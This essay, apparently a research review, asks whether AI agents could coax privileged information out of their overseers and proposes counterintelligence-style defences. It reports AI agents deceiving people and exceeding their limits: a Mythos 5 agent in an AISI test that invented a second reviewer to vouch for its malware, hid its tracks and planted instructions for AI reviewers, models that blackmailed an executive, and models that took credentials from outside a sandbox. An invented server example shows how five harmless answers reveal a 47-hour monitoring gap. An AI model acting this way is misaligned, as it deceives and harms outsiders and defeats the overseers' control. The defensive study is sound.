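The general warning cut password disclosures from 14 to 8 but barely changed disclosures of the phone number, which fell only when the instructions listed direct numbers as an example of confidential information. These figures are rough because each group had 20 people, but the pattern is plausible. People already know that a password is secret, but they may need someone to tell them that a phone number is, and the same is true of much of what an overseer knows about monitoring.

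Of the 116 calls in which volunteers disclosed nothing, 48 ended with the volunteer putting the caller off without refusing outright, for example by offering to transfer the call or suggesting an email to the company's general address. The caller then hung up. Longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed, perhaps because people had more time to become suspicious.

The password was fictitious, so the volunteers had nothing to lose by revealing it, and their job was to help callers. Both factors probably raised the disclosure rates. The volunteers also received only a one-minute video and some written instructions instead of proper training. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against applying the percentages directly to the real world.

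A larger and more recent experiment produced lower figures, but it measured a different outcome, whether people would comply with a scam call. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of such calls. The overall compliance rate was 16.5%. For calls about a relative in distress, up to 36% would or might have complied. Some AI voices were as persuasive as human callers or slightly more so. Heiding and colleagues nevertheless think the main risk comes from the lower cost of AI calls, because human callers are unprofitable at American wages, while several of the AI systems appear to be profitable.

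*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the same study, also reports that people who often use AI were no better at identifying AI voices, and that persuasiveness predicted compliance whether or not people thought the caller was human. The second finding is more relevant to overseers because they already know they are talking to an AI system.

Employees also give away real credentials over the phone. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) quotes researchers on a campaign in the first half of 2025 in which attackers persuaded employees to provide credentials and authorise a doctored version of a business application. The employees' organisations later received extortion demands. The campaign makes it harder to dismiss the volunteers' behaviour as a product of role-play, although it is not evidence about AI callers.

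### A week of friendly messages

An engineer may work with the same assistant for months, far longer than the minutes a phone call lasts. The closest experiment to such long-term use lasted a week. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend someone by text message and later steer them into a fake investment. In the experiment, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp every day with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI agent running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The conversations were friendly but not romantic.

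On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported more trust in the AI agent, which one called "a very good listener", and most sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The comparison with humans is weak. The AI agent recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some of the difference may come from the apps. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal duties, so they lacked a professional scammer's experience and had little reason to try hard. The AI agent's own success rate is more informative, since nearly half of the participants did what it asked after a week of acquaintance.

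Installing an app is more like an overseer approving an action than revealing a secret. In real scams, disclosure comes much earlier. A former scam worker told Gressel and colleagues that staff had to learn a target's age, job, city, family background and daily schedule within the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Friendly conversation is also hard to police. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, apparently because each message looked harmless.

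### Tests between models, and tests of persuasion

Experiments on people are slow and raise ethical problems, so some evaluations use models on both sides of the conversation. In OpenAI's MakeMeSay, an early example, one model has to get another to say a codeword and fails if the other model works out the word. This resembles elicitation because the target must not notice. However, the codeword is an ordinary word that the target has no reason to protect, so a high score shows skill at steering a conversation rather than at overcoming reluctance. Google DeepMind's 2024 persuasion tests used human participants, and in some of them a model had a hidden agenda, such as getting the person to click a link or run code. The models tested are now several generations old.

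In scam simulations, the target has something to protect. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired eight models as scammers and victims in 18,648 conversations. The scam succeeded in 4.1% of the Chinese conversations and 5.4% of the English ones. About a third in each language ended with the victim identifying the scam, and many others reached the ten-turn limit without a result. These low rates don't show that people would resist as well, because the instructions told the victim model that it might be in a suspicious situation, and an engineer at work wouldn't normally get that warning. The study also left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused to play the scammer. Yuan and colleagues say that their success rates do not estimate how well scams work in reality.

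The strongest results from recent models concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders across nearly 19,000 conversations. The models changed people's political attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than champion debaters did, and were over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. The paper raises the possibility that a misaligned system could influence its auditors, but does not test this.

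Such results may not predict how well AI systems elicit information, for two reasons. First, the models' advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Their replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received coaching. An elicitor has to get the other person to talk, and can sometimes do this by repeating two words. Second, changing what people think does not predict what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes and behaviour were not correlated. Disclosure is a behaviour, so researchers need to measure it directly.

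### How far this carries to overseers

Success rates for credentials should be lower among trained staff, because an engineer who guards a production key has more to lose than a volunteer reading an invented password off a screen. The engineer probably also has a policy to cite, like the user in *Power of Words* who refused to share a work password. However, the phone experiment suggests that warnings alone will not bring the rates to zero.

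The same reasoning is less reassuring for information that no policy covers. Few organisations tell staff not to reveal how often anyone reads an agent's logs, or whether the customer accounts in a test are real. An overseer may be about as open with these details as the volunteers who gave away the chief executive's number before hearing that it was confidential.

Overseers are also easier to question in some respects, because they expect an assistant to ask them for things, including credentials and approval. An assistant in the middle of a task usually has a reason to ask, while a stranger on the phone has to invent one. An assistant can also wait months until a question comes up naturally. Most of these experiments gave the system only one session, so they provide little evidence about this approach.

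None of these experiments tested whether an AI system could elicit privileged information from working overseers, so any percentage for overseers is still a guess. Most of the experiments also used models from 2024 or early 2025. A better test would give a harmless secret to staff who use an assistant every day, give the assistant a hidden goal of learning it, and run for several weeks.

Even a low disclosure rate could be enough for a system that works with a whole team, because it needs only one person to answer. If an assistant talks to 30 engineers and each has a 5% chance of revealing a particular fact, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. This assumes that the conversations are independent, which they would not be if the first engineer to find a question odd warned the others.

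## What AI systems have done without being told to

In most of the disclosure experiments, researchers instructed a model to collect information or to win people over. These experiments measure a system's ability to get information out of people, not its inclination to try without being told to. A model that often tries to draw out passwords could be worse at it than one that never tries.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, considers a model's inclination to misbehave much harder to measure than its ability to do so, because testers have to create a convincing opportunity to misbehave and see whether the model takes it. Accidents are therefore valuable evidence, because they involve real people and are unscripted. The most informative accident so far happened in July 2026 during AISI's own tests, when an AI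 agent invented several people to get a stranger's approval.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI measured how well models can attack computer networks by having agents try to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a small network built for the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two such networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

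That agent first tried the permitted routes and failed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes what it did next. It noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and searched there for a project from which the machine might be downloading software. It chose a project belonging to developers who had nothing to do with the test. If the agent could slip malicious code into the project and the machine then downloaded it, the agent would gain access to the machine. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack.

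Anyone can propose a change to a public project, but one of the people who maintain it has to approve the change, so the agent needed a human's approval. It used the Tor anonymity network and a proxy service to get past GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and submitted its code as a fix for a crash. It also researched the maintainers, emailed them under invented names and sent them files.

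SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts how Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent denied this from one account, then used a second account, posing as another programmer, to write that it had reviewed the code and seen no malware. The first account thanked the second for the "independent verification". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces part of AISI's technical report on the incident. According to the report's summary of the model's reasoning, the model planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that "it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

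XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when a reviewer pointed out problems in the code, the agent called them an "honest mistake", appeared to fix them and tried to add the malicious part again. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

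The false reviewer resembles one of the strategies in *Power of Words*, in which a chatbot appealed to what other people do. The researchers in that study supplied the strategy, but the instructions in this case contained nothing similar. The model came up with the second reviewer, the timing and the thank-you message itself while trying to finish a network exercise.

The other eight Mythos 5 runs involved people less directly. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

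### How people noticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code change, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, unsanctioned activity had been going on in one run or another since 25 July. AISI admits that it had no real-time monitoring for the evaluation, and that its general network monitoring picked up the traffic only after the fact. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*.

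Both discoveries depended on evidence outside the conversation. AISI saw odd network traffic, and Demir had code he could examine. The agent's friendly messages to the maintainers did not prompt either discovery. An assistant that gets an engineer to reveal a review schedule does not need Tor and leaves no malware behind, so neither discovery offers much reassurance that elicitation would be detected. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

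### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had deliberately made misbehaviour easy. It switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and left the internet open to measure the most that the models could do. The agents did not break out of anything. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the technical report as acknowledging that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do online. The instructions for some tasks also mistakenly prohibited the intended route, which left the agent with little or no chance of succeeding within the rules.

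AISI stresses that these were a few events under very specific conditions, and that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The public does not have access to the models in this form. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 was available only by invitation, for defensive security work.

Some observers think the conditions explain nearly all of this behaviour. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American. Willison likewise found it unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, infers instead that the behaviour is hard to train away, because agents from several developers have now taken routes that their operators had not authorised, even though the developers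 have enormous commercial reasons to prevent it.

Mitchell's point limits how far the incident applies to ordinary work, since an agent asked to speed up some tests hasn't been told to attack anything. But a request to hack a network explains the malicious code better than it explains the imaginary colleague who vouched for it. The faulty instructions don't explain everything either, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. The most important factor seems to have been that the agent was stuck and had to get past a person to proceed. That happens constantly in offices, where the person is often an overseer.

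### Did the agent take its targets for real people?

It matters whether Mythos 5's reasoning treated the maintainers it was deceiving as real people or as characters in an exercise. It called them "personas" during the run, and AISI did not resolve the question in its first report.

In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident without an internet connection. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and removed wording that wrongly described the people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They let the model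 continue from the edited summary and, separately, asked it direct questions about the situation.

With all 16 additions in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still continued in 3 of 25. About four additions were enough for the model to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it could give that answer and still continue the attack.

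Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also attacked in conditions where they said that this would harm somebody. For three of them (Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), this mismatch nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends on how the question is worded. Even so, an overseer will not learn much by asking an assistant whether it would ever coax information out of staff.

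Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that an AI agent was running the project, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, all of which supported the conclusion that let the task continue. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training has rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, although they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence on the cause as indirect.

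An agent could similarly justify asking an engineer a covert question by reasoning that she is surely allowed to share the answer. Nobody has shown a model doing this, but it would be a small step from the reasoning described above.

### How often models do this

To find out whether the July behaviour was a fluke, the same researchers built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models through them several times each. The models had an in-scope target and a record of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often a model went after an uninvolved third party instead. The stages of such an attack included creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and finally trying to deliver malicious code.

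| Model | Developer | Runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The last column understates some models' willingness to deceive. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and influenced a reviewer in 6%, but it often ran out of room before it could go further.

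The two zeros at the bottom also have different explanations. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. Mythos 5 gave up in one run after failing to get an email address and a GitHub account. Opus 5.5 and the remaining models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A low rate in the first group may therefore reflect a lack of ability more than a lack of inclination, and the rate could rise as successor models get better at overcoming obstacles. OpenAI's three models fit that pattern, with rates of 0%, 7% and 32% from oldest to newest.

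Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. The rate for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, and METR's review may settle some of the open questions. METR's separate agreement with Anthropic covers four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

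### Secrets and credentials that a model comes across

*Teaching Claude Why* starts from blackmail tests in a study of 16 models that Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers gave each model access to a simulated company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair, though no one had suggested it.

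The executive told the model nothing, so this was not elicitation. The model found the fact in messages it had permission to read, then threatened him with it. The study is still relevant to what models are inclined to do, because they used private information against an overseer, though a fictional one, without being told to.

Another set of tests examined whether models would use credentials they found for themselves. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine what a model can reach, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

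That is a large improvement, but it concerns models taking keys they find, which they can do without asking anyone. If engineers lock the keys away, a model still inclined to get one would have to get it from a person, or possibly another agent, and a low rate of taking does not show what it would do then. Scientific American reported in August that, according to OpenAI's researchers, agents had used an internal software store as a message board for weeks to share credentials and assignments, and had re-created the board by another method after the company deleted it.

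### Cases involving a system's own overseers

No AI system in these cases coaxed privileged information out of its own overseers. The maintainer in the AISI incident was a stranger, and the agent sought his approval more than any information he had. The blackmailed executive was an overseer, but he knew what was happening. In the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, the models that coached people to disclose confidential information were helping it reach outsiders.

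This is little reassurance because the large searches for misbehaviour targeted something else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected those with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the remaining 9.2 million. The scan found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious. But a chat in which a model got someone to reveal a monitoring schedule would have reached the second stage only if it also contained a web address or a similar sign of internet access. An earlier, narrower search also missed one of the four break-ins, though these were much more conspicuous than a leading remark.

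iTnews reports that AISI has scanned around 40,000 of its own past evaluation transcripts for behaviour like that seen in July. In those evaluations, an agent typically works alone for many steps, so it has few overseers to question. If elicitation succeeds, the overseer does not notice it and so cannot report it.

The AISI incident remains the closest real case. An agent needed something that only a person could grant, studied that person, invented colleagues to vouch for it and timed its messages to hide the connection between them. To elicit sensitive information from its overseers, such an agent would have to seek a fact instead of an approval and target the people it works for. The first change looks easy, but the second is harder to judge because a model that deceives a stranger on the internet may still be candid with its own users, and the July runs included no user it could have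 deceived.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a task that requires a fact a colleague is not supposed to share, without telling the agent how to get it. They could then count how often the agent asks for the fact openly, reports that it is stuck, or starts a conversation about something else.

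## How counterintelligence finds elicitors, and what carries over to AI

During a conversation, the target cannot really tell whether it is social or an attempt at elicitation. NCIS acknowledges this in its guidance and adds that elicitation is easy to disguise and deny. Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping hostile spies, therefore relies mostly on evidence that investigators can gather later, such as other people's reports, records of who looked at what, and signs that somebody has used the information. AI systems leave far better records than human elicitors do, but they lack some of the things that have given human spies away, such as bank accounts.

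### Reporting and pooling

NCIS's rule of thumb is that staff should report any conversation that makes them uneasy. If they waited until they were sure someone was eliciting information, they would report almost nothing. US government employees also have a formal duty to report contacts in which someone seeks unauthorised access to sensitive information, or in which they suspect that a foreign organisation is targeting them. According to the Department of the Interior's staff brochure *Elicitation & Recruitment* (2020), employees don't have to work out what the other person intended, because that is the job of the security and counterintelligence officers who receive the reports.

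Those officers can also combine reports to work out what an elicitor is after. NCIS warns that disclosures that seem harmless individually can together compromise national security, and the Department of the Interior compares them to pieces of a puzzle that someone collects over a long period. If six engineers at different firms each mention a stranger who was curious about cooling, each report reveals little, but an officer who reads all six can see that somebody wants to know how a particular engine is cooled.

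DCSA pools reports from companies that do classified work. Its director said in 2025 that it had received more than 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts in the previous year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). A second official gives similar figures in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, with 30,000 contacts a year, of which 4,000 or 5,000 are credible. So officials consider only about a tenth to a sixth of the reports serious or credible, even though someone found each contact suspicious enough to report.

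DCSA uses the credible reports to identify which technologies, companies and people foreign collectors are targeting. In one DCSA breakdown of the collectors' methods, exploiting experts, for instance through paid consultations, accounted for 21% and exploiting business relationships for 16%. But GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2026 that DCSA's computer system lacks the analytic capabilities to identify risks and regional trends easily.

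The first step is the weakest because it depends on somebody feeling uneasy, and good elicitation leaves people feeling they had a pleasant chat. DCSA oversees about 13,000 facilities, so 32,000 reports amount to two or three per facility each year, and nobody knows how many contacts went unreported.

With an AI system, defenders depend much less on staff feeling uneasy, because they can log every written conversation. But they lose the filter that human reporting provides. Staff meet inquisitive strangers rarely enough to report them, whereas an assistant may ask an engineer twenty questions in a morning.

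### Five harmless answers

In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. The agent keeps notes that carry over from one conversation to the next. In one week, it asks five overseers one question each.

| Overseer | The agent's question | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tom, security analyst | "What time should the daily summary reach you?" | "Nine. That's when I go through your logs. I'm done by ten." |
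| Priya, engineer | "Can I rename the log folder, or does anyone besides Tom open it?" | "Only Tom. Go ahead." |
| Ines, team lead | "Tom is on leave next Thursday and Friday. Who should get the summary?" | "Nobody. He'll catch up on Monday." |
| Jonas, on-call engineer | "Will it wake you if I restart a server at night?" | "Only if the site goes down. The pager ignores everything else." |
| Mei, storage manager | "The log disk is filling up. Should I clear it?" | "No need. Logs delete themselves after 72 hours." |

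Each question has an ordinary reason, and none of the answers is secret, but together the answers reveal a gap in the monitoring. Next week Tom will finish reading the logs at ten on Wednesday and won't look again until nine on Monday. By then the system will have deleted all logs from before nine on Friday, because it keeps them for only 72 hours. The agent can therefore act for 47 hours, from ten on Wednesday until nine on Friday, without leaving a log that anyone will read, as long as it keeps the site running.

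A reviewer who read these five chats one at a time would probably pass them all, and the overseers would have nothing to report. In a pooled log sorted by subject instead of by user, the reviewer would see the exchanges side by side and could tell that the same system had learned five different facts about the same safeguard from five people in one week.

The number of questions alone is weak evidence. Suppose the agent asks 200 questions a week, and on average two of them concern logs or alerts. If such questions arise independently, five or more will come up by chance in about one week in 19. Stronger evidence is that the answers fit together so neatly, and that the agent went to five people when Tom could probably have told it everything. Even so, an honest agent with five separate jobs might have asked the same people the same questions.

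The company can act before it knows the agent's purpose. Someone else can read the logs at nine on Friday, when the system still holds everything since Wednesday. This closes the gap with little effort, and the reviewer can also check what the agent does between Wednesday and Friday.

Pooling would miss spoken conversations that nobody transcribed, and questions spread over many months might not stand out. A log that indexed only the agent's questions would also miss elicitation techniques that don't use questions, so the log should also index what the overseers disclosed.

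### Baselines and access records

Investigators also look for departures from a person's baseline, or normal behaviour. However, CREST summarises evidence that earlier exposure to a person helps others recognise when that person is telling the truth, but not necessarily when they are lying. If the same holds for AI systems, an engineer who has worked with an assistant for a year may be no better than a newcomer at noticing a deceptive remark.

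Counts are more useful than impressions, so a company could track how often an assistant asks about monitoring and whether the rate changes after an update or after the assistant reads an outside document. If the assistant has been eliciting information since its first day, its baseline will already include the elicitation, so the company should also compare it with other systems doing the same work.

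Investigators can use access records after a leak to list everyone who could have seen the information, or before one to look for people who open files their jobs do not require. The cases of the spies Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen show how much both uses depend on someone reading the records.

### Aldrich Ames

Ames was a CIA officer who sold secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and then to its Russian successor, from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. He carried many of these secrets out of the office in bags, so his case involved theft more than elicitation.

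When he worked in Rome in the late 1980s, though, one officer noticed that he was always asking colleagues a lot of questions, supposedly to keep up with intelligence. Others recalled that towards the end of his posting he often asked about cases unrelated to his past or current job. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), none of these colleagues recorded this at the time. One of his subordinates searched the office database and concluded that he was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but did not tell any senior manager.

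The CIA gave Ames two polygraph (lie detector) tests while he was spying, and he passed both. In 1986 he reacted when asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked on Soviet cases and worried about being approached, and the examiner accepted this.

In 1991 the CIA also investigated Ames's background. Colleagues told the investigators that he lived beyond his salary, and one said they would not have been surprised to learn that he was a spy. These findings reached the Office of Security on the day of the polygraph, too late for the examiner to use them. Ames had trouble with a question about foreign contacts, came back four days later and passed with a different examiner. The officer who assessed the background investigation saw no counterintelligence implications in it. Passing the polygraph also made the team looking for the spy less suspicious of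 Ames.

Access records only narrowed the search. By August 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team had listed 198 CIA employees with access to the operations that the KGB had broken up in 1985 and 1986. The team picked out 29 of them for closer attention, and its members conceded that they relied more on judgment than on rigorous method in choosing them.

Investigators exposed Ames through his finances. A colleague had reported in November 1989 that he seemed to be living beyond his means, and an investigator found no sign of a mortgage on the $540,000 house he had bought. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the inquiry. In 1992 the team obtained bank records showing large deposits and matched many of them to Ames's meetings with a Soviet embassy official.

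Each half of that evidence had an innocent explanation. Ames's superiors had approved the meetings because they thought he was assessing the official as a possible source, and he had told colleagues that his wife's family was rich. As with the five overseers' answers, the pattern appeared only when someone combined the records.

### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Soviet and then Russian intelligence in three periods between 1979 and 2001. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the FBI never gave him a polygraph or asked him for a financial disclosure form. The FBI reinvestigated his background once in 25 years and did not resolve several warning signs from that inquiry.

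Hanssen made thousands of searches in the FBI's case system for information he had no need to know, and he regularly searched for his own name and address. The system could produce an audit trail, but the FBI reviewed these trails only when someone alleged wrongdoing. The inspector general concluded that an audit would have identified him as worth investigating.

Reporting failed as well. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser drawer and other suspicious incidents. The supervisor dismissed the matter, and the FBI had no central office that collected such reports.

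The FBI also could not trace the leaks by working backwards from its losses. When it learned in 1986 that the Soviets had arrested two of its most important sources, it could not tell which of its staff had known about them, because its document controls were poor and people had ignored need-to-know limits. In the 1990s it pursued an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's leaks.

The FBI eventually identified Hanssen by buying evidence. In NPR's *Robert Hanssen*, the historian Thomas Boghardt says the FBI paid a Russian source $7 million for the KGB's file on him. The file did not name Hanssen, but it came with a recording of his voice and a bag with his fingerprints on it.

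In AISI's July 2026 tests, nobody was watching the agents in real time, which closely parallels the unread audit trail. More important for AI, Hanssen came across the FBI's search for the spy, who was Hanssen himself, in the same case system in 1999 and followed it from there. An AI agent with broad access to a company's files might do the same, so the pooled log and the reviewers' notes need to be stored where the agent cannot read them.

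The Ames and Hanssen cases understate the value of routine checks, because people whom fear of detection kept from spying do not become famous cases. Hanssen told his interrogators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Nobody has shown that the prospect of detection deters AI systems in the same way, and it might instead lead them to ask more carefully.

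### Limiting information and marking it

Need-to-know limits reduce what an elicitor can get from any one person. In January 1986, after its first losses, the CIA division that ran Soviet operations sharply cut the number of staff with access to them. New operations then seemed to survive. The new limits may not be the only reason, because Ames had left his job in the division for language training three months earlier.

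After the Ames case, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that CIA employees tell their supervisor whenever a colleague tried to obtain classified information that the colleague had no apparent reason to know. If the supervisor could not find a plausible explanation, the matter would go to the CIA's counterintelligence centre. The rule suits elicitation because it does not require anyone to prove bad intent, and it would have covered Ames's questions in Rome.

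A company could apply the same recommendation to its AI systems. It would first have to decide what each system needs to know, and then judge from context whether a particular question falls within that need. The company can also limit what the overseers know. If Ines had not known whether anyone was covering for Tom, she could not have told the agent. But the example also shows that splitting knowledge among several people gives little protection against a system that talks to all of them.

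Marked information is a distinctive detail, true or false, that defenders give to only one recipient so that its later use shows who passed it on. For example, an investigator might tell each of three suspects a different date for the same meeting and see which day the other side turns up.

The CIA ran a related kind of test in late 1985, when it suspected that the KGB had penetrated its communications. It used probes meant to provoke a reaction and saw none, even though Ames was selling CIA secrets at the time. A reaction to marked information can be strong evidence of a leak, but the lack of one may only mean that the other side is being careful or that the leak is somewhere else.

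AI systems suit this method in some ways, because a company can run many copies and tell them different things. In the server example, the company could tell half of the copies that logs last 72 hours and the other half that they last 24. A copy that believes the 24-hour figure would also consider Saturday safe, since a log from Saturday would be gone by Monday morning. If those copies did something forbidden on Saturday and the others did not, the false detail would be the likely explanation.

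The test works only if the two groups cannot share information and no document they can read gives the true figure. The forbidden act must also be one that no legitimate task requires, because an honest agent might have its own reasons to plan work around log deletion. A system that recognised the test might do nothing.

### Training the people

Organisations also try to make targets more alert. CREST states that information campaigns against telephone social engineering work after one week but are "useless after two weeks". The figures match those in Bullée, Montoya and colleagues' *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016). In that experiment, four students phoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, told them their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program to fix the problem.

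Some of the staff had received a leaflet about scams by email, along with a card holder with an instruction to verify all requests. Of the 26 people who received no warning, 12 (46%) ran the program. Among those warned, 1 of 11 (9%) ran it one week after the warning, and 6 of 11 (55%) ran it two weeks after.

"Useless" is a strong conclusion to draw from 11 people at one university. If three of the six who ran the program had hung up instead, the rate after two weeks would have been 27%, and the warning's effect would have seemed to fade more gradually. Bullée and colleagues also counted anyone who could not remember the leaflet as unwarned, even if the person's department had received it, so the comparison group may include people who received the warning but forgot it.

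The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers reported probabilities of 2% and 3% that chance alone would produce gaps as large as those between the one-week group and the other two groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better than the test they used, gives about 6% for both. Warnings quite plausibly fade, but the experiment does not establish how fast.

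Other research gives moderate support for training. CREST's *Psychological manipulation* advises that one round of training is not enough because the effect is brief, and that repeating the same message does not work either. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, which pooled studies from 2015 to 2021, found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium effect. The most effective programmes combined tips and warnings with training material and focused on recognising fraudulent web addresses.

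Elicitation offers nothing as definite as a web address, which people can learn to inspect. The callers in the Twente experiment also made an open request, which is easier to refuse than a remark that invites a correction. Overseers might gain more from learning which facts are sensitive than from learning to spot manipulation. In the phone experiment, a list of examples cut disclosures of the chief executive's number.

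### The case for AI counterintelligence

Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, proposes that intelligence agencies appoint officers to watch their AI systems much as they watch staff with security clearances. Graves, who teaches intelligence and security studies at The Citadel, an American military college, starts from the CIA's plans to build AI co-workers into its analytic platforms within a couple of years. Those systems would help draft the judgements that reach the president, and they could distort what the agency believes by choosing which reports to summarise.

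Graves considers counterintelligence relevant when a system has trusted access, some discretion and enough influence to shape what the institution sees, while its own process remains hard to inspect. She does not want to treat every fault this way, since a false answer is a problem of accuracy and a software vulnerability is one of cybersecurity. Her closest parallel is Kim Philby, who ran the anti-Soviet section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, while spying for the Soviets. Besides stealing secrets, he worked where MI6 decided what its information meant.

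The AI counterintelligence officer would work for the agency, not for the company that supplied the model. Each day the officer would review which agents had used which datasets, which reports they had helped to shape, and whether they behaved differently when the stakes were high. Models would also undergo the equivalent of periodic reinvestigation, with new checks whenever their training changed or developers discovered new kinds of failure. Graves points out that a company that patches a model still cannot recall an intelligence estimate, so if a model proved unreliable, the officer would assess the damage by tracing the conclusions and decisions that had relied on its work.

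She argues by analogy and doesn't test whether such an officer would catch anything. The history she cites supports some of the officer's duties better than others. The inspector general's findings on Hanssen are a good argument for a daily review of access. Reinvestigation has a weaker record, since Ames was reinvestigated in 1991 and seemed less of a risk afterward than before.

The officer's duties cover datasets and finished reports, and they also leave out elicitation. An agent that learned a monitoring schedule by questioning five colleagues would not need to open a restricted dataset. The daily review should also cover which people each agent questioned and what those people disclosed.

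### What changes when the suspect is a model
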